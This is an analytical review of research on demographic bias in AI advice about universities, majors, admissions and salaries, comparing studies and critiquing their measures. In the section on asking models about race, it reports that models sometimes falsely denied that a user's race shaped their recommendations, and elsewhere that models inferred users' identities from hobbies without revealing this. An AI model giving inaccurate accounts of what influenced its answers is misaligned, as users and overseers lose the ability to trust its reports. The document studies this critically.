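Llama named one Indian university, so *Where Should I Study?* is slightly wrong to describe India as completely invisible to all three models. The paper bases this description on each model's score of zero. Llama earned 0.71 for representation, but its final score is zero because the other factor is zero, which suggests that the university it named was the lowest-ranked in India. One out of 46 is still a very poor result, and the count shows this more clearly than the score does.

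Nigeria's low score is misleading in a different way. Only two Nigerian universities are ranked, so the higher-ranked one scores 1 and the other 0, and a coverage of 0.08 means that about 8% of Llama's Nigerian recommendations were for the higher-ranked one. Both are in a ranking of the world's leading universities, so the score is weak support for the researchers' conclusion that Llama can name a Nigerian university "but not reliably a good one".

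The score also can't detect the main problem the study found, because the cap makes a country's representation look the same whether it gets slightly more than its share of recommendations or four times its share. The percentage of recommendations that went to each country is simpler and shows the skew better.

### Do larger models behave the same way?

Shailya and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to larger models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on university advice in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, using the language of the question as the cue. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as an adviser and score three universities out of ten for a student, and translated the prompt into six languages. To score each university fairly, they placed it in sets where the other two universities stayed the same.

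The title refers to a case in which GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 points in English and 10 in Chinese. To measure this more generally, the researchers took a country's average score in its own language and subtracted its average across all six languages. A positive difference means the model favoured the home country.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
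| United States | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Britain | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| China | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Japan | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| South Korea | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Germany | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| France | 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.01 |

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude had almost no home bias in English but kept much of it in Chinese and Korean. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably reduce the bias. For China, it raised GPT-3.5's bias from 0.19 to 0.68 and hardly changed GPT-4 Turbo's. Liu and colleagues also report that GPT-4 Turbo was more biased when the student was a woman, but their figures show this for only one of the five countries where English is not the main language.

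A student who writes in Chinese may be more likely to want to study in China. That would justify putting Chinese universities on a list, but it is a weaker reason to score them higher when the student has already chosen the three options. The result also complicates the finding that models favor Western universities, because Shailya and colleagues wrote their prompts in English for all 40 nationalities. A Chinese or Korean student who asked in their own language might get a list that leaned less toward the United States and Britain.

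In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models decided which of several academics should receive a scarce resource, such as a dataset that isn't public. GPT, Gemini and Claude strongly favoured academics from low-income countries. The smaller Gemma and Llama models favoured academics from the Global North, whatever their country's income. Gemma and Llama are two of the three model families in the university audit, so the Western skew found there may be partly a feature of small models.

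The other study, *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), put models in the role of an admissions officer. All of them strongly favoured applicants who were the first in their family to attend university or who qualified for a fee waiver, whereas real admissions often disfavour these groups. This is compatible with the finding that models suggest lower-ranked universities to poorer students, because a model can favour a poor applicant when it makes the decision and still predict that a university would reject them. If models do both, the advice could disadvantage a poorer student before any favourable judgement could help.

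### What models know about a student's own country

A model must use some knowledge of a person's home country to give good advice about studying or working there. In *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance*, Eze, Lunn and Berhane (2025) asked six models what a computing graduate needs for a first job in each of ten African countries, including Egypt and Zambia. They checked each of the 60 answers for four things: the local technology industry, language or culture, national policy, and local institutions. References had to be specific to count, such as the name of a Nigerian guideline rather than "local regulations".

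The answers contained 85 of a possible 240 local references, or 35%. The share was 68% for Llama 3, 50% for DeepSeek, 40% for Claude 3.5, 33% for ChatGPT-4 and 23% for Gemini. Mistral made no local references in its ten answers. The models recommended much the same skills for every country. The best answers for Kenya mentioned the mobile payment service M-Pesa, and the best for Tunisia mentioned the need for both Arabic and French.

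The measure gives an answer credit for mentioning something local, whether or not the mention is useful. Llama got credit for citing the strategy "Digital Tunisia 2020", whose target year had long passed. Eze and colleagues also collected only one answer per model and country, so the smaller differences between models may be chance, though Mistral's ten blanks are harder to explain that way. A score of 35% also can't show that African students get worse advice than others, because the same questions weren't asked about rich countries such as Germany or Canada, where the answers might be just as generic.

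*Richer Output for Richer Countries* (Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2025) compared travel recommendations for richer and poorer countries. Across about 100,000 requests to five models, recommendations for poorer countries named fewer places and were less distinctive. If the same holds for study advice, a student who asks about universities in a poorer country will get fewer and less distinctive suggestions, even when the model assumes nothing about the student.

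## When does tailoring advice to a student's race become stereotyping?

Suppose a chatbot suggests a historically Black university to a high school student. If the student wrote "keep in mind that I am Black", the chatbot is responding to what the student said, and many people would call that good tailoring. If the student gave no hint of their race and the chatbot suggests that university to everyone, race played no part. The hard case is a student who mentions only that they volunteer with the National Urban League, which mainly serves Black communities in large cities, and gets a different list of universities as a result. The student may welcome the change, may not want it, or may not be Black.

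The changed list is justified only by assuming that the volunteer is Black and that a Black student wants a historically Black university, and either assumption can be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the students who mention the organisation are Black, and that 30% of Black students and 1% of others want such a university on their list. Then about 24% of these volunteers would want one (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.01). Including one in a list of five might still be worthwhile, but recommending only such universities would not be.

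### How much each kind of cue changed the list

The hard case comes from a study by Kantharuban and colleagues, first published in 2024 with four models. The revised version covers seven models, which the researchers queried in February 2025. In the university prompts, an American high school student gives a grade average and a score on the SAT, an admissions test, and asks for five colleges with brief reasons. The student may also mention a sport, a club or a job. In the neighbourhood prompts, a new graduate with a monthly budget is moving to New York, Los Angeles, Boston or Chicago.

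The researchers signalled that a user was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian by stating it, by naming an activity or organisation that the model associated with the group, or by adding features of a dialect. The table shows the mean share for Black users who asked about universities, which is the average percentage of Black students at the recommended universities.

| Model | No cue | Dialect | Sport, club or job | Stated race |
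|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11.2 | 11.3 | 11.0 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.4 | 9.5 | 14.0 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.5 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.1 | 8.8 | 11.9 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.7 | 9.0 | 13.1 | 29.5 |

Stating a student's race multiplied the Black share by 2.6 to 3.9. Mentioning an associated activity raised the share by two to five percentage points in six of the models and made no real difference in GPT-4o mini. So the hard case happens, but an incidental detail had a much smaller effect than a direct statement.

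Dialect never changed the Black share by more than 0.7 percentage points. It had more effect for Hispanic users, whose prompts contained features of Chicano English. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, these features raised the Hispanic share from 5.8% to 8.9%. Tonneau and colleagues found that African American English had larger effects on other kinds of advice, possibly because they translated the whole request into the dialect, whereas Kantharuban and colleagues changed only a few phrases.

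Incidental details had more influence on where to live than on where to study. When Black users mentioned an associated hobby, job or amenity, the Black share of the neighbourhoods Gemini recommended rose from 11.3% to 30.8%, and for GPT-4o it rose from 12.5% to 19.7%. (Some of the published figures need care. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's neighbourhood results for associated details and stated race repeat its university results exactly, which must be a copying error. The four groups' shares for GPT-4o's universities with no cue also add up to 104%, so the categories probably overlap.)

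The models' explanations also differed by race when users stated it. "Hispanic-serving" was especially common in explanations to Hispanic users, and refers to something they had disclosed. But "practical" and "stem-focused" were especially common in explanations to Asian users, and "nurturing" and "empowering" in those to Black users, although test scores and preferences followed the same distribution in every group. These words imply wishes the students hadn't expressed, so using them is closer to stereotyping than adding a relevant university to the recommendations is.

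The evidence from wording is weaker when dialect is the only cue to a student's race. In the first version of the study, "activism" and "empowerment" were among the most distinctive words in explanations to Black users who wrote in dialect. In the revised version, the top three were "massive", "notable" and "interdisciplinary". Some words will always top such a ranking, even if the differences between groups are random.

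### What models answered when users asked about race

After each list, the researchers continued the conversation with the question "Did my race influence your recommendations?" and required a yes or a no. The results for GPT-4o's university advice to Black users were:

- no cue in the prompt: an average Black share of 9.4%
- race signalled, and the model denied using it: 11.1%
- race signalled, and the model acknowledged using it: 28.3%

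Most of the 17-point gap between the last two figures probably reflects how users disclosed their race, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o could detect when race had influenced its list. The models almost always answered yes to Black users who had stated their race, and at most 7.7% of the time to users who had only hinted at theirs. The lists with an acknowledgement are therefore mostly the lists for users who stated their race, which had nearly the same average (27.6%). A model could produce the same pattern by answering yes whenever the conversation contained the word "Black".

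The gap between 9.4% and 11.1% is a better test of the denials. If every denial were true, the lists that came with them should have had the same Black share as lists with no cue. The difference is small, though Kantharuban and colleagues report that it is statistically clear. Replacing one university in a five-item list with one whose Black share is 70 points higher raises the list's average by 14 points. One such swap in every eight lists would therefore produce the whole gap, and seven of every eight denials would still be true.

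The size of the gap also varied. For Black users of GPT-4o mini, the share was practically the same after a denial (11.18%) as with no cue (11.17%). For Hispanic users of Llama 3.1 405B, it was 4.3 percentage points higher after a denial (10.1%, compared with 5.8% with no cue).

A student who asks whether race affected a list of recommendations may get a false denial, though the denial isn't necessarily a lie. The model generates its answer from the conversation so far, as it does any other text, and the conversation contains no record of what caused the list.

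White users almost never got a "yes" when they asked whether their race had affected the recommendations, even if they had asked the model to keep it in mind. Those answers may well be accurate, because the recommendations barely changed when users said they were White.

### Why leaving race out is not neutral

Deleting every cue about a student's race would give all students roughly the lists that White students get now, because lists with no cue already resemble those for White users. For GPT-4o, the average White share was 77.6% with no cue and 79.7% when the user said they were White.

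Some models also seem to treat users of unknown race as White. Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess the user's race from prompts with no racial cues. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B guessed "White" almost every time, while GPT-5.2 answered "unknown". GPT-5.2's answer is an improvement, but a model that answers "unknown" may still recommend the same universities as before.

The default list shows that a rule of ignoring race favours the students whose preferred list is closest to it. The resemblance doesn't prove that the default list is bad for a Black student. Large, well-known American universities may simply have mostly White student bodies, and the study measured who attends a university, not whether it would suit the applicant.

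Students who reveal their race may also get recommendations from a narrower range of universities. In the first version of their study, Kantharuban and colleagues pooled all the universities that the models recommended to each group and calculated the share of that group's undergraduates who attend one of them. The share was over 50% for White students and under 35% for each of the other groups, although every group received the same number of recommendations. A Black student who doesn't mention their race could therefore get a list much like a White student's, drawn from a wider range than if they had mentioned it.

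### Guessing identity from hobbies

*Implicit personalisation* means tailoring an answer to traits the model has inferred but the user has not stated. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández studied it in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), using 14,000 artificial conversations. In each one, a user introduces themselves and then makes six requests about food, drinks, hobbies or their character. Some users mention things that stereotypes link to a group, such as miso soup, and others mention neutral things, such as bread. The researchers tested three small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

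To check whether the models inferred the user's group, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict that group from the numbers a model computes internally. The probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of Gemma's conversations when the user's interests were stereotypically Asian, and in 7.4% when they were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

Users would have struggled to discover this. When they asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But after a conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, one user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

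The models sometimes misidentified users who stated their group at the start of a conversation and then mentioned interests associated with another. For White users of Gemma, the probe detected the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. Llama was more reliable on race, but the probe still found the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of its conversations. A user who says he is a man and then discusses clothing design could get advice meant for a woman.

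These results probably overstate what happens to most students, because few people mention six stereotyped interests in a row. The probe also has a limitation. It shows that a classifier can extract a group from the model's internal numbers, but the model may not use that information when it gives advice. (The researchers also tried to correct the models' internal picture of the user, which belongs with the remedies.)

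Ordinary conversations seem to reveal much less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to identify users' characteristics from 7,481 conversations that paid participants had held with chatbots. On a 100-point accuracy measure, Kimi scored 68.4 for ethnicity, whereas always guessing the most common group would have scored 73.2. Kimi beat that strategy only for gender and English proficiency.

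The topic of a conversation can still affect groups differently even if the model doesn't guess anyone's identity. In the 2026 study, models suggested lower salaries after conversations about looking for a job. Younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why their suggested salaries were slightly lower on average. Something similar could happen in the hard case. If the National Urban League and historically Black universities often appear together in the training text, mentioning one can make the model more likely to mention the other. This could happen without the model assuming anything about the student's race, and a White volunteer would get the same result.

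### Guessing culture from names

A name is even weaker evidence about a user than a hobby, but models still base assumptions on it. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 900 first names from 30 countries on four open models and GPT-4o mini. They told each model the user's name and asked general questions about food, clothing and traditions. Another model judged whether each answer favoured the culture associated with the name, and its judgements matched human ones for 91% of 300 sampled answers.

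Adding a name raised the average share of answers that favoured the culture associated with it from 0.1% to 5% for clothing, and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. The increase was between 20 and 35 percentage points for names from Japan, Korea, India and the United States, while some Swiss, Canadian and Swedish names made suggestions from their own culture less common.

Names shared by several countries show why a name is a poor way to learn about someone. In a study by Pawar and colleagues, users called Carlos got mainly Mexican suggestions in 13.3% of answers and American ones in 10.7%, but Brazilian ones in only 4.5% and Portuguese ones in 1.2%. The researchers also asked models directly where names came from. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, the models listed Canada as a possibility but named a different country when limited to one answer. The study calls this *flattening*, because a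 dominant culture absorbs the others.

None of the questions were about universities, and a wrong guess about dinner does little harm. A student called Carlos from Lisbon would have more to lose if a chatbot assumed he was Mexican and advised him on fees and visas accordingly. He would also have less reason to suspect that the chatbot had guessed his background than a student who had just read a list full of historically Black universities.

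### Ignore race, wait for a request, or disclose its use

A chatbot could follow a rule of never using a student's race. The best argument for this rule is the history of redlining, in which lenders and landlords confined minority families to certain areas of many American cities. Kantharuban and colleagues warn that it is dangerous for a model to assume that race determines even part of what a user wants. Under this rule, two students with the same grades and preferences would get the same list, but the comparison with no-cue prompts shows that it would be much the same list White students get now. The rule would also stop a chatbot from helping a student who asks outright for universities with many Black students.

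Kantharuban and colleagues prefer that a model use race only when the user wants it to, and otherwise rely on neutral assumptions. They accept that a user's wishes are often unclear. A student who writes "Keep in mind that I am Black" tells the model that race matters but not how. The student might want a historically Black university, or a large state university with an active Black student society.

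More seriously, waiting for a request helps the students who already know what to ask for. A student who has never heard of historically Black universities can't request them, while a White student gets a closely matched list without saying anything. The rule might also rarely apply. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of signalling identity and pointed out that some of the usual ones are rare in real conversations. They were particularly wary of conclusions based on very explicit statements of identity.

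A developer might reply that the model should guess from group averages because this will help more students than it harms. The same defence comes up when Facebook shows advertisements for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users. The Intercept (2024) reports that Korolova, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote two studies of Facebook's advertising, rejects this defence because nobody can disprove it. Outsiders can't tell whether the algorithm has detected what a person wants, copied biases from old data, or learned what people click on. She thinks Facebook should have to prove that its advertising reflects real preferences.

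The claim is easier to test for chatbots. Researchers could show students two unlabelled lists, one produced with the cue and one without, and ask which they would rather use. Kantharuban and colleagues invented their users, so their study doesn't measure how many would have welcomed the changed list. If most National Urban League volunteers preferred that list, the case for calling it a stereotype would be weaker but would not disappear, because the others would still get advice based on other people's preferences.

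The third rule lets the model use race but requires it to say so. Kantharuban and colleagues consider this the minimum and also want users to be able to control how a chatbot uses their identity. In the hard case, the chatbot would explain that it had added historically Black universities because of the student's volunteering, and offer a list without them. A student who isn't Black could correct the mistake, and one who had never heard of these universities would learn that they exist. This seems the best of the three rules for the hard case, because it doesn't depend on the student knowing what to ask for.

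Its weakness is that the chatbot has to identify what influenced its answer. The models' denials were sometimes false, and their acknowledgements may have mostly repeated what the user had said. When a topic or dialect changes the advice without any guess about race, there is no assumption to disclose. A developer could get around this by having the chatbot rerun the request without the personal detail and show the student what changed. But two lists can differ by chance, so the chatbot would need many runs to establish that the detail made a difference.

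## Does bias shrink when the model knows more about the student?

Bias usually shrinks when a model has concrete facts about the student, such as grades and attendance. In one large test, those facts cut the average difference between labelled and unlabelled students by almost two-thirds. Longer descriptions without such facts did not reliably help, and some produced larger differences. Most of this evidence comes from models rating students for someone else, so it applies less directly to students asking a chatbot for advice.

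### Why facts might reduce bias

Economists distinguish several reasons why an adviser might treat groups differently. An adviser who simply prefers one group practises *taste-based discrimination*, and more information about a student may not change that. An adviser who practises *statistical discrimination* knows little about the student and fills the gap with a belief about the student's group. In a simple version,

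estimate = w × (student's own record) + (1 − w) × (group average)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the record becomes more informative. For two students with identical records, the estimates differ by (1 − *w*) times the difference between their groups' averages. Suppose an adviser believes that affluent students average 3.2 on a four-point scale and low-income students 2.4. Without any records, the adviser rates two such students 0.8 apart. If they have identical records and *w* is 0.75, the gap falls to 0.2.

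A language model may behave similarly, because a label such as "low-income" has less influence on the answer when the prompt contains more relevant text. If the formula described models well, extra information would never widen or reverse a gap between groups.

### 243,000 ratings by simulated counsellors

Adamczyk and colleagues tested six models as school counsellors and varied how much they told the models about the student. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek Chat v3.2, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and a Gemini Flash model. Each vignette described "a student" or the same student with one of 14 labels: eight combinations of race and gender, four levels of family income or class, and two immigrant backgrounds.

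The researchers wrote vignettes for ten situations, including college counselling, course placement and discipline, at nine levels of information. They made ten versions of each vignette and asked three questions about each version. That gives 15 × 9 × 10 × 10 × 3 = 40,500 answers per model.

A low-income student's college counselling vignette looks like this at two of the levels:

- **Minimal:** "A low-income student is being evaluated for college recommendations."
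- **Strong metrics:** the student has a grade average of 3.8 out of 4, 96% attendance and no disciplinary issues, belongs to two clubs, volunteers regularly, and has teachers who describe them as excellent and motivated.

Other levels gave average or weak metrics, a vague description with no numbers, or metrics that contradicted the teachers' opinion.

In six of the ten situations, answers to the three questions were consistent enough to average. In those six, about 15% of the comparisons with the unlabelled student were statistically significant, and the clearest pattern was by class. In graduation planning, when the model had minimal information, low-income students scored 0.59 below the unlabelled student and affluent students 0.39 above, a gap of almost one point on a four-point scale. In college counselling, the gap was 0.89.

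The table shows how the average size of the differences, ignoring their direction, changed with concrete information.

| Labels | With little information | With metrics |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.19 (vague descriptions) | 0.07 (concrete metrics) |
| Income and class | 0.31 (minimal) | 0.08 (average metrics) |
| Race and gender | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The fall from 0.31 to 0.08 is about what the formula would give if the metrics had three-quarters of the weight. Models seem to show a similar pattern when they make clinical decisions. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues collected about two million answers from twelve models. When the diagnosis was ambiguous, models were up to 12 percentage points less likely to refer some groups for mental health care than a patient with no sociodemographic label. Clearer diagnostic information reduced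 the differences.

### More text is not always more information

Some of the largest differences in the counselling study appeared when the prompt described the student in vague negative terms, such as inconsistent and sometimes disengaged. In graduation planning, the models rated Asian female students 0.62 above an unlabelled student with the same description, and African American female students 0.50 above. Both differences are similar in size to the 0.59 penalty for low-income students in the minimal vignettes. Neutral background information can also increase a difference. The advantage of Asian female students in college counselling rose from 0.36 to 0.46 when the vignette also gave their school year and described them as typical students, but included no grades.

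The results for vague negative descriptions are less unequal than they look, because almost every label, including White, raised the rating above the baseline. In graduation planning, Asian and African American female students, at 0.62 and 0.50, were only 0.12 apart. Greater leniency toward students with any label is odd, but it does little to favour one labelled student over another. If the average of 0.19 for vague descriptions includes these cases, as it seems to, part of it measures the effect of having a label rather than inequality between groups.

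Concrete metrics reversed one difference instead of shrinking it. The models rated the cause of a student's difficulties from 1 (lack of effort) to 4 (outside circumstances). With a vague positive description, immigrant students scored 0.25 below the baseline, meaning the models attributed their difficulties more to lack of effort. With average metrics, they scored 0.30 above it. Working-class students showed almost the same reversal. The formula doesn't allow this. However, the vignettes differed in the student's performance as well as in precision, since one described a hardworking student and the other an average one. Models may be more likely to attribute mediocre results to circumstances when a student's background suggests hardship.

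### One model improved little, and another had little bias to begin with

Adamczyk and colleagues report that concrete metrics did not reduce DeepSeek Reasoner's bias. With average metrics, it still rated labelled students a mean of 0.29 above the unlabelled one, while the other models' differences approached zero. It favoured all the racial groups, including White students, but treated middle-class and affluent students less favourably than the other models did. The difference was positive for most labels, which again suggests that having a label generally raises the rating, so this exception may matter less for fairness between groups than its size suggests.

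Grok 4.1 Fast showed the largest differences by class. It penalised low-income and working-class students most and favoured affluent students most. GPT-5.2 was the least biased overall, and only the working-class label made a statistically significant difference to its ratings.

A model's average can hide opposite biases in different situations, though. DeepSeek Chat rated low-income students only 0.03 below the baseline on average. But it was close to the typical model, and the typical penalty reached 0.59 in minimal vignettes about graduation, so penalties at one level of information probably cancelled bonuses at another. GPT-5.2's averages were small both by label and by level of information, which is reassuring, but each of them combines very different cases.

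The choice of model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the amount of detail. A low-income student who gives a short description might lose little with GPT-5.2 but more with Grok.

### A coarse scale can hide a remaining bias

Academic metrics, such as a grade average, may reduce the measured bias without making the demographic label less influential inside the model. Suppose a model with little information is equally likely to rate a student 2 or 3, and a label triples the odds of a 3. The probability of a 3 rises from 50% to 75%, which raises the average rating by 0.25. Now suppose a grade average has already raised the probability of a 3 to 95%. The same label still triples the odds, but the probability rises only to about 98% and the average rating by 0.03.

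This is an improvement for a student who needs only the rating, because the label hardly changes it. But open advice involves many more choices. A grade average of 3.8 almost settles whether a student should apply to university, but it doesn't indicate whether they should study nursing or engineering, so a stereotype could still affect which subject the model recommends.

*BanglaBBQ*, a test of stereotypes in Bangladesh, shows that bias depends heavily on whether the text contains the answer. Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026) described two people, such as a graduate of a religious school and someone else, and asked models which of them fitted a particular description. When the text didn't contain the answer, the correct answer was "unknown". In English, GPT-4.1 mini instead gave stereotyped answers 47 percentage points more often than answers that went against the stereotype. For Gemini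 2.5 Flash, the difference was 14 points.

When the text did contain the answer, both models were right 99.9% of the time in English, and did equally well whether the answer confirmed or contradicted the stereotype. Two small Qwen models did less well on a separate set of questions adapted from an American test, where they were 4 to 6 points less accurate when the facts contradicted the stereotype.

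Course advice is much more like the questions whose answers are not in the text. Even when a student lists their grades, interests and plans, several options remain reasonable. That may be why models in *Where Should I Study?* still suggested social policy to women with strong engineering backgrounds.

### What changed when GPT-4 knew students' interests

In *AI-Augmented Advising*, Lekan and Pardos (2025) gave GPT-4 much fuller descriptions of real students. They surveyed 33 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, who had not yet chosen a major, asking about their favourite and least favourite courses, interests, strengths and possible careers. GPT-4 then recommended one of 111 majors for each student, first without demographic information and then after being told the student's gender and ethnicity, and whether a parent had worked in a STEM job.

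Ten of the 33 recommendations changed. An African American woman's recommendation changed from history to African American studies, and a White woman's from astrophysics to ancient Greek and Roman studies. These changes look like stereotyping, but others went against stereotypes. A Latina student's recommendation changed from legal studies to data science, and an African American man's from environmental science to environmental engineering.

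This is the most realistic test of whether a detailed description makes demographic information irrelevant, and the result suggests that it doesn't always. But ten changes are too few to establish a direction, and some would probably have occurred if GPT-4 had answered the original prompt again. OpenAI released this version of GPT-4 in 2023, and both the model and the way people use chatbots have changed a lot since then.

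### When extra detail brings bias back

In hiring, a model that has a candidate's whole CV can still become biased when it is given more information about the employer. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, along with several open ones. The models showed little bias in a simple setting. Adding the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, led to differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men.

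The strict cut-off may have moved more candidates close to the borderline, where a small influence can change a decision, but that wouldn't explain the effect of a company's culture. Neither detail helped the model judge the candidate. If a student mentions that a university is very selective, the model's advice might similarly become more sensitive to the student's identity, though Karvonen and Marks did not test this.

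Details about a student can also reveal a group that the student has not mentioned. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) asked GPT-4o to infer students' gender and first language from their essays. When the model gave an answer rather than "uncertain", it was right about gender 86% to 96% of the time and about first language 75% to 87% of the time. For some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had identified them correctly. The inference may not have caused the errors, because an essay with more signs of a second language is easier to identify and perhaps also harder to score. Still, a student who pastes in a personal statement to give the model more information may unintentionally reveal their gender or first language.

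### Hardship as a reason to admit a student

Universities may consider hardship when deciding whom to admit, so a model playing an admissions officer might use a student's background even when it has complete grades. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, by Nghiem and colleagues, tested this with 30,000 invented applicants to 60 American universities. Each profile included the applicant's grades, SAT score, activities, leadership and awards, as well as their school type, postcode, whether they qualified for a fee waiver and whether they were the first in their family to attend university.

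The table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds of admission (the number of acceptances divided by the number of rejections), with the other factors held constant. The researchers ranked applicants by academic and extracurricular performance and divided them into five groups. Llama is missing from the table because it rejected nearly every applicant.

| Model | One performance group higher | First in family | Fee waiver |
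|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.73 | 1.89 | 2.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 5.75 | 2.04 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.45 | 10.30 | 1.86 |

For Qwen, being the first in the family to attend university helped an applicant about as much as moving up two and a half performance groups. Given each university's acceptance rate, Gemma admitted 27% of top-performing applicants from the poorest fifth to the most selective universities, more than four times its rate for the richest fifth in the same performance group.

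Complete records did not remove the effect of class here, probably because the models treated hardship as a reason for admission rather than using it to guess missing grades. When Nghiem and colleagues required the models to explain their decisions, about two-thirds of a sample of 60,000 explanations mentioned whether the applicant was the first in their family to attend college, though an explanation may not reflect what caused the decision. Many American universities consider an applicant's circumstances, so favoring applicants who have faced hardship is not in itself a mistake. But the models sometimes counted the absence of hardship against strong applicants, which departs from the universities' guidelines.

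This is the reverse of the class bias in the counselling study, where the models predicted a student's prospects instead of choosing whom to admit. The two studies also used different models, and those in the admissions study were small and date from 2024. Even so, evidence that more information makes a model fairer in one role does not show that it will do so in another.

### How human advisers compare

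Experiments on human counsellors also find bias when the student's record is detailed. Francis, de Oliveira and Dimmitt (2019), in *Do School Counselors Exhibit Bias in Recommending Students for Advanced Coursework?*, gave counsellors transcripts that were identical except for the name. The counsellors rated each student's preparation and decided whether to recommend Advanced Placement (AP) Calculus, a university-level course for high school students.

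According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary, the experiment's analysis covered 152 people with high school counselling experience who volunteered at a conference. Black girls with strong academic and behavioural records were 20 percentage points less likely to be recommended than students with the same record and no name. For borderline records, the gap was 25 points for Black girls and 11 points for White boys. A strong record therefore reduced the penalty for Black girls only slightly, if at all. These percentages are imprecise because the sample was small for so many combinations of names and records.

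However, *What's in a Name? Can Name-Blind Evaluation Reduce Bias in AP Course Recommendation?* (2024), a later experiment by the same researchers, found that White boys were more likely to get a recommendation even after controlling for how prepared each student seemed. But hiding the names did not help any group, and could do harm.

In *Disentangling Sources of Bias*, Francis, de Oliveira and Dimmitt set out to separate taste-based from statistical discrimination among counsellors. Their experimental plan, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, includes scores from the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, on some transcripts but not others. If counsellors use race and gender to fill gaps in their knowledge, the scores should narrow the differences between groups. The planned sample grew from 240 counsellors to about 1,300, which would give a much more precise answer than the 2019 experiment.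 This design is the closest human counterpart to the nine levels of information in the counselling study.

Class bias is well documented among teachers. In many European countries, a teacher's recommendation helps decide whether a child enters a more or less academic type of school. Batruch, Geven and colleagues (2023), in *Are tracking recommendations biased?*, reviewed 27 studies and found that these recommendations were biased against disadvantaged children, while the evidence on ethnicity was mixed. The models in the counselling study also showed their most consistent bias on class. But with minimal information, they rated African American female students 0.37 above the baseline in college counselling, whereas earlier research found that teachers underestimate such students. Adamczyk and colleagues think this may be overcorrection from training.

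None of this shows whether a chatbot is more or less biased than a school counsellor. Adamczyk and colleagues compared their models with published studies in which people assessed different students on different scales. A difference of 20 percentage points in recommendations for calculus can't be converted into tenths of a point on a scale of future prospects.

Lekan and Pardos had GPT-4 and 25 university advisers assess the same students. The advisers agreed with GPT-4's choice of major for 33% of the students and rated its recommendations 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness. Only one adviser assessed each student, so it isn't clear whether two advisers would have agreed with each other more often. The researchers also didn't change the students' identities in the advisers' version, so they couldn't measure the advisers' bias.

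No study discussed here has given human advisers and models the same student records and varied the student's identity for both. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) makes the nearest comparison, between models' choices among immigration applicants and the choices people made in an experiment that varied the applicants' identities. People penalised applicants from Iraq, Somalia and Sudan, but the models did not. Both slightly preferred women. The models also favoured more privileged groups in other ways and exaggerated some of the human biases.

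## Do the same cues shift advice about jobs, pay and money?

The same cues often shift advice about jobs, pay and money. In the largest recent test, four models advised women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men. In some other tasks, similar cues made no difference or favoured women.

Amounts of money are easier to compare than lists of courses. Nursing may be a worse suggestion than medicine for one student and a better one for another, and a taxonomy may put both in the same category. A salary target of $120,000 is $5,000 higher than one of $115,000 however the jobs are classified, and most candidates would prefer it, though asking for too much can lose someone an offer.

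### Two studies of salary negotiation

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, began with open-ended requests modelled on those of professionals who had used an AI negotiation coach. Each candidate was 35 or 45 and negotiating for a job as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. The 6,000 requests otherwise differed only in whether the candidate was a woman or a man. Men got higher salary recommendations in all six combinations of age and occupation, by an average of $2,408.

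The second study was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. They sent 20,000 requests to each of four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This time only a first name and matching pronouns indicated gender. Every model recommended higher amounts to men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude.

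The average gap across the four models was $5,820, but Claude accounts for about two-thirds of it. The other three models average roughly $2,500. Born and colleagues therefore put more weight on the gap's consistent direction than on its average size.

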